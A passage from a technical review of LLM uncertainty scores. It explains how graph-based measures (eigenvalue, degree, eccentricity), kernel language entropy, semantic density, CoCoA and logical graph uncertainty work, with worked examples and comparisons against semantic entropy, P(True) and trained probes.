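However, counting zero eigenvalues is useless on real similarities. An entailment model almost never returns a probability of exactly 0, so nearly every pair has an edge, however weak. The graph then has one component and one zero eigenvalue, no matter how much the answers disagree. Small eigenvalues can be used instead. If only weak edges join two groups, an eigenvector can take different values on each group while keeping the sum in the identity small, so its eigenvalue is small but not zero.

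The eigenvalue score counts these small eigenvalues in part:

$$U_{\text{EigV}}(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{m} \max(0, 1 - \lambda_k)$$

An eigenvalue of 0 adds 1 to the count of meanings, an eigenvalue of 0.2 adds 0.8, and any eigenvalue of 1 or more adds nothing. For the sotorasib answers, the score is 1 + 1 + 0 + 0 + 0 = 2. If the similarity between the two groups were 0.1 instead of 0, one of the zero eigenvalues would rise to 0.19 and the score would fall to 1.81.

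Eigenvalues of a normalised Laplacian can be greater than 1, and without the cut at zero, such an eigenvalue would subtract from the number of meanings. The review *Advanced Graph Clustering Methods* (2024) gives the general upper limit as 2.

If no eigenvalue of $L$ exceeds 1, the score can be computed from the degrees alone. The eigenvalues of a matrix add up to its trace, and each diagonal entry of $L$ is $1 - 1/d_j$, so the score equals $\sum_j 1/d_j$. The three G12C answers add 1/3 each and the two G12D answers add 1/2 each, for a total of 2. When every similarity is 0 or 1, each group adds 1 whatever its size, so a split of 4 to 1 also scores 2.

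Normalising keeps many weak similarities from adding up to a strong one. If five answers each have a similarity of 0.2 to the others, the unnormalised Laplacian, $D - W$, has one eigenvalue of 0 and four of 1. The same formula would then give a score of 1, which indicates that all five answers share one meaning. With the normalised Laplacian, the score is 2.78.

### The eccentricity score

The eigenvalue score gives no value for a single answer. Eccentricity does, by turning the eigenvectors into coordinates. The program takes the $k$ eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues, each scaled to length 1, and gives answer $j$ the position

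$$v_j = [u_{1,j}, \dots, u_{k,j}]$$

von Luxburg explains that spectral clustering, a standard way of finding groups in data, uses the same change of representation because groups are easier to separate in the new coordinates. Lin and colleagues do not go on to form groups. They subtract the average position from each answer's position and measure what remains:

$$v'_j = v_j - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} v_i, \qquad U_{\text{Ecc}}(x) = \sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{m} \|v'_j\|^2}, \qquad C_{\text{Ecc}}(x, s_j) = -\|v'_j\|$$

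An answer far from the centre gets low confidence, and a question whose answers are widely spread gets high uncertainty.

For the sotorasib answers, the two eigenvectors with eigenvalue 0 place each of the three G12C answers at $(1/\sqrt{3}, 0)$, or (0.577, 0), and each of the two G12D answers at $(0, 1/\sqrt{2})$, or (0, 0.707). The average position is (0.346, 0.283). Each G12C answer is 0.365 from the average, and each G12D answer is 0.548. The squared distances are 0.133 for each G12C answer and 0.3 for each G12D answer. Over all five answers they add up to 1, so the eccentricity score is 1. Software may return a rotated pair of eigenvectors, but rotation doesn't change the distances.

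A 4-to-1 split also has an eccentricity of 1, although the confidence scores change:

| Split | Answer | Degree confidence | Eccentricity confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 2 | G12C | 0.60 | −0.365 |
| 3 to 2 | G12D | 0.40 | −0.548 |
| 4 to 1 | G12C | 0.80 | −0.224 |
| 4 to 1 | G12D | 0.20 | −0.894 |

Both confidence scores favour the larger group, right or wrong, and more strongly when its majority is larger.

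The eccentricity score depends heavily on how many eigenvectors the program keeps. If it kept all $m$ of them, the score would be $\sqrt{m-1}$ for every question (2 for five answers), whether or not the answers agreed. Lin and colleagues keep only the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues fall below a cutoff, which they choose from values between 0.4 and 0.9. LM-Polygraph, an open-source implementation, uses a default cutoff of 0.9, according to its documentation page *lm_polygraph.estimators.eccentricity module*. The same page links a lower norm to greater uncertainty, the reverse of Lin and colleagues' definition.

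As an uncertainty score, eccentricity behaves much like a count of the eigenvalues below the cutoff. Each eigenvector has length 1, so the squared coordinates of all the answers add up to $k$, the number of eigenvectors kept. Subtracting the average position lowers this total by at most 1, so the score lies between $\sqrt{k-1}$ and $\sqrt{k}$. In practice it is usually close to $\sqrt{k-1}$, because the first eigenvector is nearly constant unless some answers have a much higher degree than others.

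### Which scores register balance

The next table gives the scores for every way of splitting five answers when similarities are 0 or 1 and the eccentricity cutoff is below 1. The values were calculated from the formulas, not taken from published results. The last column repeats the discrete semantic entropy from the previous section.

| Split of five answers | Eigenvalue | Eccentricity | Degree | Discrete semantic entropy |
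|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.32 | 0.500 |
| 3, 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.48 | 0.673 |
| 3, 1, 1 | 3 | 1.41 | 0.56 | 0.950 |
| 2, 2, 1 | 3 | 1.41 | 0.64 | 1.055 |
| 2, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 1.73 | 0.72 | 1.332 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 5 | 2 | 0.80 | 1.609 |

If the answers form $c$ groups, and group $i$ holds a share $q_i$ of them, the formulas reduce to

$$U_{\text{EigV}} = c, \qquad U_{\text{Ecc}} = \sqrt{c - 1}, \qquad U_{\text{Deg}} = 1 - \sum_{i=1}^{c} q_i^2$$

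The eigenvalue and eccentricity scores depend only on the number of groups and rank questions in the same order, so their AUROCs would be identical. Of the three scores, only the degree score distinguishes a single differing answer from an almost even split.

Eccentricity doesn't reflect how evenly the answers are split between groups because of how it scales the coordinates. An answer in a group of $n$ lies at a distance of $1/\sqrt{n}$ from the origin, so the squared distances in each group add up to 1, whatever the group's size. Von Luxburg describes a version of spectral clustering that rescales every answer's coordinates to length 1. If eccentricity included that step, its square would be $m$ times the degree score in this example, giving 2.4 for the 3-to-2 split and 1.6 for the 4-to-1 split.

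The degree score and discrete semantic entropy put the seven splits in the same order, but with ten answers their orders can differ. A split of 5 to 5 has a degree score of 0.50 and an entropy of 0.69. A split of 7, 1, 1 and 1 has a lower degree score, 0.48, but a higher entropy, 0.94. This is because entropy gives more weight to rare meanings, while the degree score depends more on the size of the largest group. Neither order is correct in general. A model that gives two answers equally often may be less reliable than one that usually gives the same answer and occasionally gives a different one, but this has to be tested empirically.

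### Similarities between 0 and 1

Graded similarities are the main reason to use a graph, and two answers are enough to show their effect. Let their similarity be $a$. Each answer has degree $1 + a$, and the Laplacian has eigenvalues 0 and $2a/(1+a)$. The scores are

$$U_{\text{EigV}} = 1 + \left(1 - \frac{2a}{1+a}\right) = \frac{2}{1+a}, \qquad U_{\text{Deg}} = \frac{1-a}{2}$$

Eccentricity is 1 if the second eigenvalue falls below the cutoff and 0 otherwise.

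| Similarity | Eigenvalue | Degree | Eccentricity, cutoff 0.9 | Eccentricity, cutoff 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 1.67 | 0.40 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.25 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 1.11 | 0.10 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 1.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If "Olympia" and "Greece" had a similarity of 0.5, the eigenvalue score would be one and a third meanings. As similarity rises, the degree score falls linearly, while the eigenvalue score falls fastest at the start. Eccentricity drops from 1 to 0 at a similarity of 0.82 with the higher cutoff and 0.25 with the lower one, so for two answers it gives a yes-or-no result, as clustering does.

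Reordering the samples can change the clustering algorithm's result, but it doesn't affect the graph-based scores, because the program compares every pair of answers and uses all the similarities at once. The drawback is that ten answers always take 45 comparisons, even if they all agree.

### Entailment against contradiction

The two similarities based on an entailment model differ in how they treat neutral pairs, in which the answers don't conflict but neither follows from the other. The classifier's three probabilities add up to 1, so the contradiction-based similarity, one minus the probability of contradiction, equals the probability of entailment plus the probability of neutral. It is therefore never lower than the entailment-based similarity, and a clearly neutral pair scores high on it but low on the entailment-based one.

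Lin and colleagues use a question about the plague of Athens to illustrate a disagreement between the entailment similarity and the contradiction-based similarity. Two invented answers on the same subject, "It killed Pericles" and "It broke out in 430 BC", are compatible, but neither implies the other. If the classifier assigns 0.02 to entailment, 0.95 to neutral and 0.03 to contradiction in both directions, the entailment similarity is 0.02 and the contradiction-based similarity is 0.97.

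If five answers were all related in this way, the eigenvalue score would be 4.63 with entailment and 1.02 with contradiction. The degree scores would be 0.78 and 0.02. For the same answers and classifier, the entailment scores would therefore indicate almost five separate meanings, while the contradiction scores would indicate almost complete agreement.

The contradiction-based result is more sensible for an open question such as "What happened in the plague of Athens?", because different true facts are no sign of confabulation. It is riskier for a question about which disease caused the plague. "Typhoid" and "smallpox" conflict because the question asks for a single cause, but if the classifier labels them neutral, they get a high similarity score despite the disagreement.

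The two measures differ less on the launch date of BSkyB. Suppose again that three samples give "1998", "1 October 1998" and "3 March 1998". With a perfect classifier, the two full dates have a similarity of 0 under either measure. The year has a similarity of 0.5 to each full date under entailment and 1 under contradiction.

| Similarity measure | Eigenvalue | Degree | Eccentricity, cutoff 0.9 |
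|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 1.83 | 0.44 | 1.41 |
| Contradiction | 1.50 | 0.22 | 1.00 |

Under the contradiction measure, the year links the two conflicting dates into one connected component. The looser clustering test from the previous section found either one or two clusters, depending on the order of the answers, and the eigenvalue score is halfway between those counts. Under the entailment measure, the eccentricity score depends on the eigenvalue cutoff. The eigenvalues are 0, 0.33 and 0.83, so lowering the cutoff from 0.9 to 0.5 drops the eigenvector for 0.83 and reduces the score from 1.41 to 1.00.

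Published comparisons do not settle which similarity to use. *LM-Polygraph* (2023) reports the eigenvalue score with all three measures for the open model Vicuna-v1.5-7B. On CoQA, which asks questions about given passages, the prediction-rejection ratio was 0.20 with entailment, 0.18 with contradiction and 0.14 with word overlap. On bAbI QA, another question-answering dataset, the order was reversed, with 0.32 for entailment, 0.35 for contradiction and 0.43 for word overlap. Both sets of results use ROUGE-L to grade answers. ROUGE-L measures word overlap with a reference answer, so it may favour a similarity that is also based on word overlap. When the bAbI answers were graded with BERTScore, which uses a language model's representations, entailment scored higher than contradiction, at 0.53 against 0.45.

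Vashurin and colleagues compared entailment with word overlap on newer models, measuring the ratio up to 50% rejection. For GPT-4o-mini, the eigenvalue score averaged 0.42 with entailment and 0.40 with word overlap across three datasets. For Stable LM 2 12B Chat, a smaller open model, the averages were 0.38 and 0.29. Most of that gap came from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, where entailment scored 0.23 and word overlap 0.05. Entailment was the safer choice in these tests, though word overlap did almost as well for GPT-4o-mini.

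## Later measures: graded similarity, direction of entailment and token probabilities

Semantic entropy ignores partial similarity between answers. The graph-based scores account for it, but they average the two directions of entailment and do not use token probabilities. Later measures use some of the information left out by these earlier ones, and most of the evidence for the later measures comes from the papers that introduced them.

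### Kernel language entropy

In *Kernel Language Entropy*, Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues (2024) object that semantic entropy treats "apple" as no closer to "granny smith" than to "house". Like Lin and colleagues, they start from a similarity graph, but they compute an entropy from it. In the version that performed best, each direction of a pair of answers scores 1 for entailment, 0.5 for neutral and 0 for contradiction, and the edge weight is the sum of the two scores.

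The program then forms the unnormalised Laplacian, $L = D - W$, and computes the heat kernel:

$$K = e^{-tL}$$

If one unit of heat starts at answer $i$ and flows along the edges of the graph, $K_{ij}$ is the amount at answer $j$ after time $t$. Heat flows faster between similar answers. The program rescales the kernel for $N$ answers so that its diagonal adds up to 1:

$$\rho_{ij} = \frac{K_{ij}}{N\sqrt{K_{ii}K_{jj}}}$$

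The eigenvalues of $\rho$ are never negative and also add up to 1, so they behave like probabilities. Kernel language entropy is their entropy:

$$\text{KLE}(x) = -\sum_k \lambda_k \ln \lambda_k$$

Physicists call this the von Neumann entropy and use it to measure how mixed a quantum state is.

Two answers joined by an edge of weight $w$ give a Laplacian with eigenvalues 0 and $2w$. The heat kernel then has eigenvalues 1 and $e^{-2wt}$, and rescaling divides both by their sum. At $t = 1$ the results are:

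| Edge weight | Eigenvalues after rescaling | Kernel language entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 and 0.500 | 0.693 |
| 0.5 | 0.731 and 0.269 | 0.582 |
| 1 | 0.881 and 0.119 | 0.365 |
| 2 | 0.982 and 0.018 | 0.090 |

Full agreement gives 0.365 nats if similarity runs from 0 to 1 and 0.090 if it runs from 0 to 2, whereas semantic entropy would be 0 in both cases. At the default setting, $t = 0.3$, ten answers that all agree score 0.15 out of a possible 2.30, and five score 0.68 out of 1.61. Every question with full agreement gets the same minimum, so the ranking of questions is unaffected, but the right threshold depends on the number of samples, as it does for the degree score.

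Raising $t$ lowers this minimum, but if edges connect all the answers, even weakly, the heat spreads evenly as $t$ grows and the entropy falls towards zero whether or not the answers agree. Nikitin and colleagues choose $t$ by adding edges step by step to an artificial graph and rejecting values at which the entropy collapses too early. This method needs no labelled questions and worked about as well as tuning $t$ on them.

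For the five answers about the target of sotorasib, a perfect classifier gives weight 2 within each group and 0 between the groups. At $t = 0.3$ the scores are:

| Split of five answers | Kernel language entropy | Discrete semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.68 | 0 |
| 4, 1 | 1.10 | 0.500 |
| 3, 2 | 1.33 | 0.673 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.61 | 1.609 |

Unlike the eigenvalue and eccentricity scores, kernel language entropy distinguishes a 4-to-1 split from a 3-to-2 split.

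Nikitin and colleagues prove that their method generalises semantic entropy, in the sense that for any clustering there is some kernel whose von Neumann entropy equals the semantic entropy. They construct this kernel by giving each cluster a block in which every entry is the cluster's probability divided by its number of answers, and setting all other entries to zero. For the sotorasib answers, all the entries within the two blocks are 0.2, the non-zero eigenvalues are 0.6 and 0.4, and the entropy is 0.673. This result does not extend to the heat kernel, which gives an entropy of 1.33 for the same answers at $t = 0.3$.

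Nikitin and colleagues ran 12 models on five datasets and report that the heat kernel outperformed all their baselines overall. For Llama 2 70B Chat, its AUROC averaged 0.79 over the five datasets, against 0.70 for semantic entropy. For Falcon 40B Instruct, the averages were 0.79 and 0.75, although the heat kernel did slightly worse than semantic entropy on Natural Questions. P(True), a simpler baseline that asks the model whether its own answer is true, averaged 0.77 with the Llama model, so it achieved much of the gain over semantic entropy without a kernel. The heat kernel's advantage was only marginal for models without instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests.

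The baselines did not include the eigenvalue, degree or eccentricity scores, which also use graded similarity. The experiments therefore support graded similarity over clustering, but do not show that a heat kernel uses it better than these older graph-based scores do.

### An adjustable entropy

The von Neumann entropy fixes how much weight rare meanings receive. Li and Du (2026), in *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, replace it with the Rényi entropy, which has an adjustable order $\alpha$:

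$$H_\alpha = \frac{1}{1-\alpha} \ln \sum_k \lambda_k^\alpha$$

A higher order gives more weight to the dominant meanings, and as $\alpha$ approaches 1 the formula approaches the ordinary entropy. In the simple case where the eigenvalues equal the groups' shares of the answers, several of the earlier scores correspond to particular orders. Order 0 gives the logarithm of the number of groups, which ranks questions the same way as the eigenvalue score. Order 2 gives $-\ln \sum_k \lambda_k^2$, which ranks them the same way as the degree score.

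The choice of order can therefore change which of two questions looks more uncertain. The earlier split of 7, 1, 1 and 1 scores higher than a split of 5 and 5 as $\alpha$ approaches 1, but lower at order 2 (0.65 against 0.69).

Li and Du also replace clusters with soft communities, which let an answer belong partly to several groups. Their program computes eigenvectors of the normalised Laplacian and converts each answer's coordinates into membership shares that add up to 1. Unlike clusters, these shares do not depend on the order of the samples. However, reversing all the signs of an eigenvector gives another valid eigenvector but different shares, so the program needs a fixed rule for choosing the signs.

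*Kernel Token Contradiction* (2026) computes the von Neumann entropy by comparing the meanings of the tokens the model could produce next, rather than the meanings of whole answers.

### Direction of entailment

Lin and colleagues average the classifier's entailment scores in the two directions. "Paris, France" implies "France", but "France" does not imply "Paris, France", so the pair gets a similarity of 0.5. A pair that scores 0.5 in both directions gets the same similarity, so the average does not distinguish a clear one-way relation from an unclear one.

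Da, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Uncertainty Quantification through Directional Entailment Graph and Claim Level Response Augmentation*, keep both directions. In their graph, the edge from answer $i$ to answer $j$ has a weight $A_{ij}$, the probability that $i$ implies $j$ plus the word overlap between the two. The table of weights is no longer symmetric, so they use a different matrix, the random-walk Laplacian:

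$$L_{\text{rw}} = I - D_{\text{out}}^{-1} A$$

The diagonal matrix $D_{\text{out}}$ contains the row sums of $A$. After the division, each row sums to 1 and gives the probabilities that a random walker at one answer moves to each of the others or stays where it is. The uncertainty score is the same sum over eigenvalues as before, $\sum_k \max(0, 1 - \lambda_k)$.

For two answers with entailment probabilities $a$ and $b$, leaving out word overlap and assuming that each answer implies itself, the score works out as

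$$U = \frac{1}{1+a} + \frac{1}{1+b}$$

"Paris, France" and "France" score 1.50, while the pair with 0.5 in both directions scores 1.33. If the two directions were averaged, both pairs would score 1.33. The directed graph separates the two cases, but the pair with a clear logical relation gets the higher uncertainty score. Swapping $a$ and $b$ does not change the score, so with only two answers it does not depend on which answer is more specific. With three or more answers, some eigenvalues can be complex numbers, and the program then needs a convention such as keeping only the real part.

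Da and colleagues also rewrote vague answers before comparing them. For the question "How many students became heroes?", one sampled answer was "These three", which an entailment model cannot easily match with a full sentence. A separate LLM, Llama 3, expanded it to "Three students became heroes". Da and colleagues then put the directed score and an older score on a common scale and averaged them.

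With GPT-3.5's answers to CoQA, adding the directed score raised the AUROC of the number of semantic sets from 0.510 to 0.666, mainly because the plain count was barely better than chance on these answers. The entailment-based eigenvalue score rose only from 0.677 to 0.681. This smaller gain is a better guide to what the new method adds to a graph-based score, though it reflects both the use of direction and the rewriting of the answers.

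### Semantic density

Qiu and Miikkulainen (2024), in *Semantic Density*, combine graded similarity with token probabilities to score one particular answer. They compare the answer $s_*$ with $M$ other answers from the model and average the similarities, weighting each comparison by the other answer's length-normalised probability:

$$\text{SD}(s_* \mid x) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{M} \bar{p}(s_i \mid x)\, k(s_*, s_i)}{\sum_{i=1}^{M} \bar{p}(s_i \mid x)}, \qquad k = 1 - p_{\text{contra}} - \tfrac{1}{2}\, p_{\text{neutral}}$$

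The similarity $k$ is 1 for entailment, 0.5 for neutral and 0 for contradiction. It equals the average of Lin and colleagues' entailment and contradiction similarities. Nikitin and colleagues also count neutral half as much as entailment.

In the earlier sotorasib example, the length-normalised values add up to 1.5 for the G12C answers and 0.5 for the G12D answers. A G12C answer therefore has a semantic density of 1.5/2.0, or 0.75, and a G12D answer has 0.25. These equal the normalised cluster probabilities in semantic entropy, because every similarity in the example is 0 or 1. The degree score's confidences are 0.6 and 0.4, because they are based only on the number of answers.

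Qiu and Miikkulainen discard duplicate samples, since an answer's probability already indicates how often the model would give it. To avoid wasting samples on duplicates, they use diverse beam search, which looks for probable answers that differ from one another. Using four comparison answers usually worked almost as well as using ten.

Qiu and Miikkulainen tested seven models on four question-answering datasets. Semantic density had the highest AUROC in 26 of the 28 combinations of model and dataset, and the degree score had the highest in the other two. The average AUROC was 0.77 for semantic density, 0.74 for the degree score and 0.62 for semantic entropy. On Natural Questions, semantic density and the degree score were almost equal, at 0.702 and 0.700. Qiu and Miikkulainen attribute the two cases where the degree score was higher to badly calibrated answer probabilities, which the degree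 score does not use.

The test put semantic entropy at a disadvantage. Each question contributed up to ten different answers, each marked right or wrong, but semantic entropy gives all answers to a question the same score and so cannot rank them. The samples also came from beam search, which distorts the frequencies that semantic entropy relies on. The new measure's lead over the degree score, about 0.035 on average, is better evidence of its value than the comparison with semantic entropy.

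### CoCoA

Semantic density adjusts the weights of the comparison answers. Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *CoCoA*, argue that these probabilities are too unstable to combine, because a model can give very different probabilities to two wordings of the same answer. They use only the probability of the answer that the user will see. Their score multiplies the uncertainty in that answer's tokens by its average dissimilarity from the samples:

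$$U_{\text{CoCoA}}(x, s_*) = u_{\text{info}}(s_*) \times \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \bigl(1 - g(s_*, s_i)\bigr)$$

The first factor can be the answer's negative log-probability or a related measure, such as perplexity, which adjusts for length. The similarity $g$ comes from a RoBERTa model trained on sentence pairs rated for similarity. If the answer is one of the samples and both methods use the same similarities, the second factor is one minus the answer's degree confidence.

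Suppose that the model gives "KRAS G12C" a probability of 0.5 and "KRAS G12D" a probability of 0.3, and that the samples split 3 to 2 with similarities of 0 or 1. The scores are then:

| Answer | Negative log-probability | Average dissimilarity | CoCoA |
|---|---|---|---|
| "KRAS G12C" | 0.69 | 0.4 | 0.28 |
| "KRAS G12D" | 1.20 | 0.6 | 0.72 |

The product is zero whenever all the samples fully match the answer, however improbable its tokens are, so a low token probability cannot reveal an error repeated in every sample. Adding the two factors would avoid this, but Vashurin and colleagues found that multiplication worked better across their tasks. They acknowledge that the choice is heuristic.

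They tested CoCoA on three models without instruction tuning. The table gives the average prediction-rejection ratio over four sets of questions, which include multiple-choice and mathematics problems:

| Score | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Falcon 3 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.397 | 0.482 | 0.479 |
| Eigenvalue | 0.388 | 0.426 | 0.498 |
| Degree | 0.422 | 0.465 | 0.543 |
| Perplexity alone | 0.532 | 0.587 | 0.627 |
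| CoCoA with perplexity | 0.571 | 0.613 | 0.647 |

CoCoA performs much better than the older sampling-based scores, but most of its advantage comes from perplexity, which needs only one answer. Comparing that answer with other samples improved the result by 0.020 to 0.039. The improvement was larger in translation, at 0.054 to 0.059, but in summarisation with Llama the comparison slightly lowered the result.

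The choice of models probably favoured methods based on token probabilities. Nikitin and colleagues found that these methods did relatively better on models without instruction tuning, and suggested that the tuning makes the probabilities less reliable. Most chatbots are instruction-tuned, so the results may not carry over to them.

### Logical graphs

A directed graph can also show which answers are compatible. *Beyond Semantic Equivalence* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) starts with the same clusters as semantic entropy and adds the relations between them. If one cluster implies another but the second doesn't imply the first, the program draws an arrow from the specific cluster to the general one. A cluster with no arrow pointing to it is a root, one of the most specific answers in the samples.

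The program gives each root its own probability plus that of every cluster it implies, then divides by the total so that the roots' probabilities add up to 1. A general answer can count towards several roots. The final score, logical graph uncertainty, is the entropy of the roots multiplied by a penalty for contradictions:

$$\text{LGU}(x) = (1 + \text{InS}) \times \Bigl(-\sum_r p(r) \ln p(r)\Bigr)$$

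InS, the incompatibility score, is the share of pairs of roots that contradict each other. The next table applies the formula to the earlier examples, assuming a perfect classifier and estimating probabilities from counts:

| Samples | Discrete semantic entropy | Logical graph uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| "1 October 1998" twice, "1998" once | 0.637 | 0 |
| "1998", "1 October 1998", "3 March 1998" | 1.099 | 1.386 |
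| G12C three times, G12D twice | 0.673 | 1.346 |
| "1998" four times, "3 March 1998" once | 0.500 | 0 |

The first row has the same pattern as the BSkyB case that semantic entropy wrongly flagged. The full date implies the year, so there is one root and no uncertainty. In the second row, the two dates each take support from "1998" but contradict each other, which doubles the entropy. The logical graph gives these samples the same score in any order, unlike the looser clustering test.

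In the last row, the one sample with a date receives all the support of the four samples that gave only the year, although none of them supports that day. An invented detail that appears in a single sample can therefore go unnoticed.

The method also depends on the entailment model being logically consistent. Dong and colleagues found that the model's implications were transitive in 97.0% of their checks and that its contradictions held in both directions in 92.8%. A model can be consistent and still wrong, so these figures don't measure its accuracy.

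The evaluation covered eight models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, four datasets and three measures of performance. Logical graph uncertainty had the best average rank and the best value in about half of the 96 comparisons. Its lead over semantic entropy tended to be larger where more questions produced answers that implied one another, as expected from how the measure works. For Falcon-7B-Instruct on Natural Questions, its AUROC was 0.752, against 0.681 for semantic entropy and 0.732 for a version of kernel language entropy. On the other three datasets, its lead over kernel language entropy was below 0.01, well within the reported error of about 0.04 to 0.05.

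## The first experiments, by the methods' authors

The researchers who designed these scores were the first to test them, in three studies published in 2023 and 2024. The studies used models from 2022 and 2023, which are much weaker than current ones. All three tested whether wrong answers had higher uncertainty scores than right ones, but they used different models, datasets and grading methods.

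| | Kuhn and colleagues | Lin and colleagues | Farquhar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 2023 | 2023 | 2024 |
| Models | OPT, 2.7 to 30 billion parameters | OPT, LLaMA, LLaMA 2, GPT-3.5 | LLaMA 2 Chat, Falcon Instruct, Mistral Instruct, 7 to 70 billion parameters |
| Datasets | TriviaQA, CoQA | TriviaQA, CoQA, Natural Questions | TriviaQA, SQuAD, BioASQ, NQ-Open, SVAMP |
| Test questions per dataset | about 8,000 | about 2,600 to 9,000 | 400 |
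| Samples per question | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Grading | word overlap | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |

### Semantic entropy against ordinary entropy

Kuhn and colleagues used OPT, a family of open models without instruction tuning. For TriviaQA, the models answered from memory, with ten solved questions in the prompt. For CoQA, they also received the passage that contained the answer. An answer counted as right if its ROUGE-L overlap with the reference answer was above 0.3. A hand check of 200 answers agreed with this rule 96% of the time on TriviaQA and 89% on CoQA.

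The main rival was ordinary entropy over wordings, with length normalisation. For the largest model, the AUROCs were:

| Dataset | Model's accuracy | Semantic entropy | Ordinary entropy | Number of semantic sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 50.6% | 0.828 | 0.802 | 0.79 |
| CoQA | 82.4% | 0.767 | 0.753 | 0.66 |

Merging answers by meaning therefore ranked one to three more pairs in every hundred correctly. The gain is small, but the study used the 2023 formula for semantic entropy, and the later correction by Aichberger and colleagues raised the AUROC on both datasets.

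Most of the signal comes from the number of semantic sets, or distinct meanings, among the sampled answers. On TriviaQA, the ten samples contained an average of 3.89 meanings when the model's answer was wrong and 1.89 when it was right. On CoQA the averages were 1.77 and 1.27, so the count was less useful there.

Kuhn and colleagues also tested the gap in probability between the model's two most likely answers as a measure of uncertainty. Its AUROC was only 0.54 on CoQA with the 13-billion-parameter model. One reason they give is that the gap can be narrow whether the two answers differ in meaning or only in wording.

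Semantic entropy's advantage over ordinary entropy grew with model size. On CoQA, it was clearly better only for the larger models, and on TriviaQA its AUROC kept rising up to 30 billion parameters. The larger models also answered more questions correctly, so it is hard to say whether size or accuracy was responsible.

The choice of grading rule made little difference on TriviaQA. When Kuhn and colleagues required an exact match with the reference answer, the model's accuracy fell to 39.4%, but the AUROC of semantic entropy stayed at 0.828, compared with 0.808 for ordinary entropy. On CoQA, exact matching lowered the two AUROCs to 0.675 and 0.673, removing nearly all of semantic entropy's advantage. They consider that rule too strict for CoQA, whose answers are longer and more varied.

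Farquhar and colleagues found a much larger advantage. They added three datasets that the 2023 studies had not used: SQuAD (questions about Wikipedia passages), BioASQ (life sciences) and SVAMP (primary-school arithmetic problems). NQ-Open consists of real Google searches. They withheld all supporting passages because the models made too few mistakes to study when given them. They used GPT-4 to grade each answer on whether it meant the same as the reference answer.

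Across all 30 pairings of six models with five datasets, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, against 0.691 for ordinary entropy. The gap of 0.099 is about four to seven times the gaps in the 2023 study. Longer answers are a likely reason. The models wrote full sentences, averaging 96 characters, which can be reworded in more ways than the few words that usually answer a trivia question. But the formula, the models and most of the datasets also changed, so comparing the two studies can't isolate the effect of length.

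The averages for the different model families and sizes all lay between 0.78 and 0.81, so the improvement with size that Kuhn and colleagues saw in OPT did not clearly recur. Farquhar and colleagues give no standard errors for these averages, arguing that they depend more on the choice of models and datasets than on the method. A single AUROC near 0.79 from 400 questions, half of them answered wrongly, has a standard error of about 0.02. Chance is not a plausible explanation for the gap of 0.099, but it could easily produce a difference of 0.02 on one dataset.

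### P(True) and the trained probe

Ordinary entropy is easy to improve on because it ignores meaning. Farquhar and colleagues also compared semantic entropy with two methods that learn from labelled examples.

The first is P(True), in which the model judges its own answer. Kadavath and colleagues proposed it in 2022. The program samples several answers and lists them in a new prompt as "brainstormed ideas", followed by the answer to be judged and the question of whether it is true or false. The confidence score is the probability that the model's next token is "True". In an example that Kuhn and colleagues reproduce, the question is who was the third president of the United States. The ideas include James Monroe, John Adams and, twice, Thomas Jefferson, and the answer to be judged is James Monroe.

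The prompt also contains solved examples, with each proposed answer labelled as right or wrong. Farquhar and colleagues used up to 20 examples, and fewer when 20 did not fit. P(True) needs no retraining, but it needs some questions with known answers.

P(True) had an average AUROC of 0.698, hardly better than ordinary entropy. It did worse in the other two studies. Lin and colleagues found that rejecting OPT's TriviaQA answers by P(True) gave an area under the accuracy-rejection curve of 20.3%, below the 25.8% for random rejection. Kuhn and colleagues also found P(True) far weaker than semantic entropy, but they note that the original work used a 52-billion-parameter model and 20 examples, while they used models of at most 30 billion parameters and 10 examples.

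Weak models may be bad at evaluating their own answers. Farquhar and colleagues saw P(True) improve with model size and thought it might become competitive for very capable models. Tests by Nikitin and colleagues already showed some sign of this, with P(True) doing better than semantic entropy on Llama 2 70B Chat. The ranking of the two methods therefore depends on the model and the set-up.

The second method is a trained probe, which Farquhar and colleagues call embedding regression. As an LLM processes text, it computes a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, from which it predicts the next token. The probe applies logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, to the final hidden state to predict whether the model's answer is right. It learns a weight for each number from questions with graded answers. Once trained, the probe needs no sampled answers, but it needs access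 to the model's hidden states.

The probe's average AUROC was 0.687. To test it on unfamiliar questions, Farquhar and colleagues also trained it on each of the other four datasets in turn and averaged the results, which were worse. A probe trained on trivia, for example, might learn which kinds of trivia questions the model answers correctly, which would help little with arithmetic problems. Semantic entropy has no training step, so it avoids this mismatch, though its entailment model could still perform badly on unfamiliar text.

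Semantic entropy also did better than probes trained on the same dataset as the test questions. But the probes might have done better with more training data, because each dataset supplied only 400 training questions, while a hidden state in these models contains thousands of numbers.

### The graph-based scores against semantic entropy

Lin and colleagues tested whether their black-box scores could match semantic entropy, which also uses token probabilities. GPT-3.5 rated each sampled answer's consistency with the reference answer from 0 to 100, and answers rated above 70 counted as correct. The researchers checked 99 ratings per dataset by hand and agreed with 98.0% on TriviaQA, 95.9% on Natural Questions and 90.9% on CoQA.

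GPT-3.5 was also one of the models being tested, so it sometimes graded its own answers. For a question about when standing for the national anthem became law, the reference answer was 22 June 1942. GPT-3.5 answered that no federal law requires people to stand, then rated this answer 100. Lin and colleagues think it relied on its own knowledge and largely ignored the reference.

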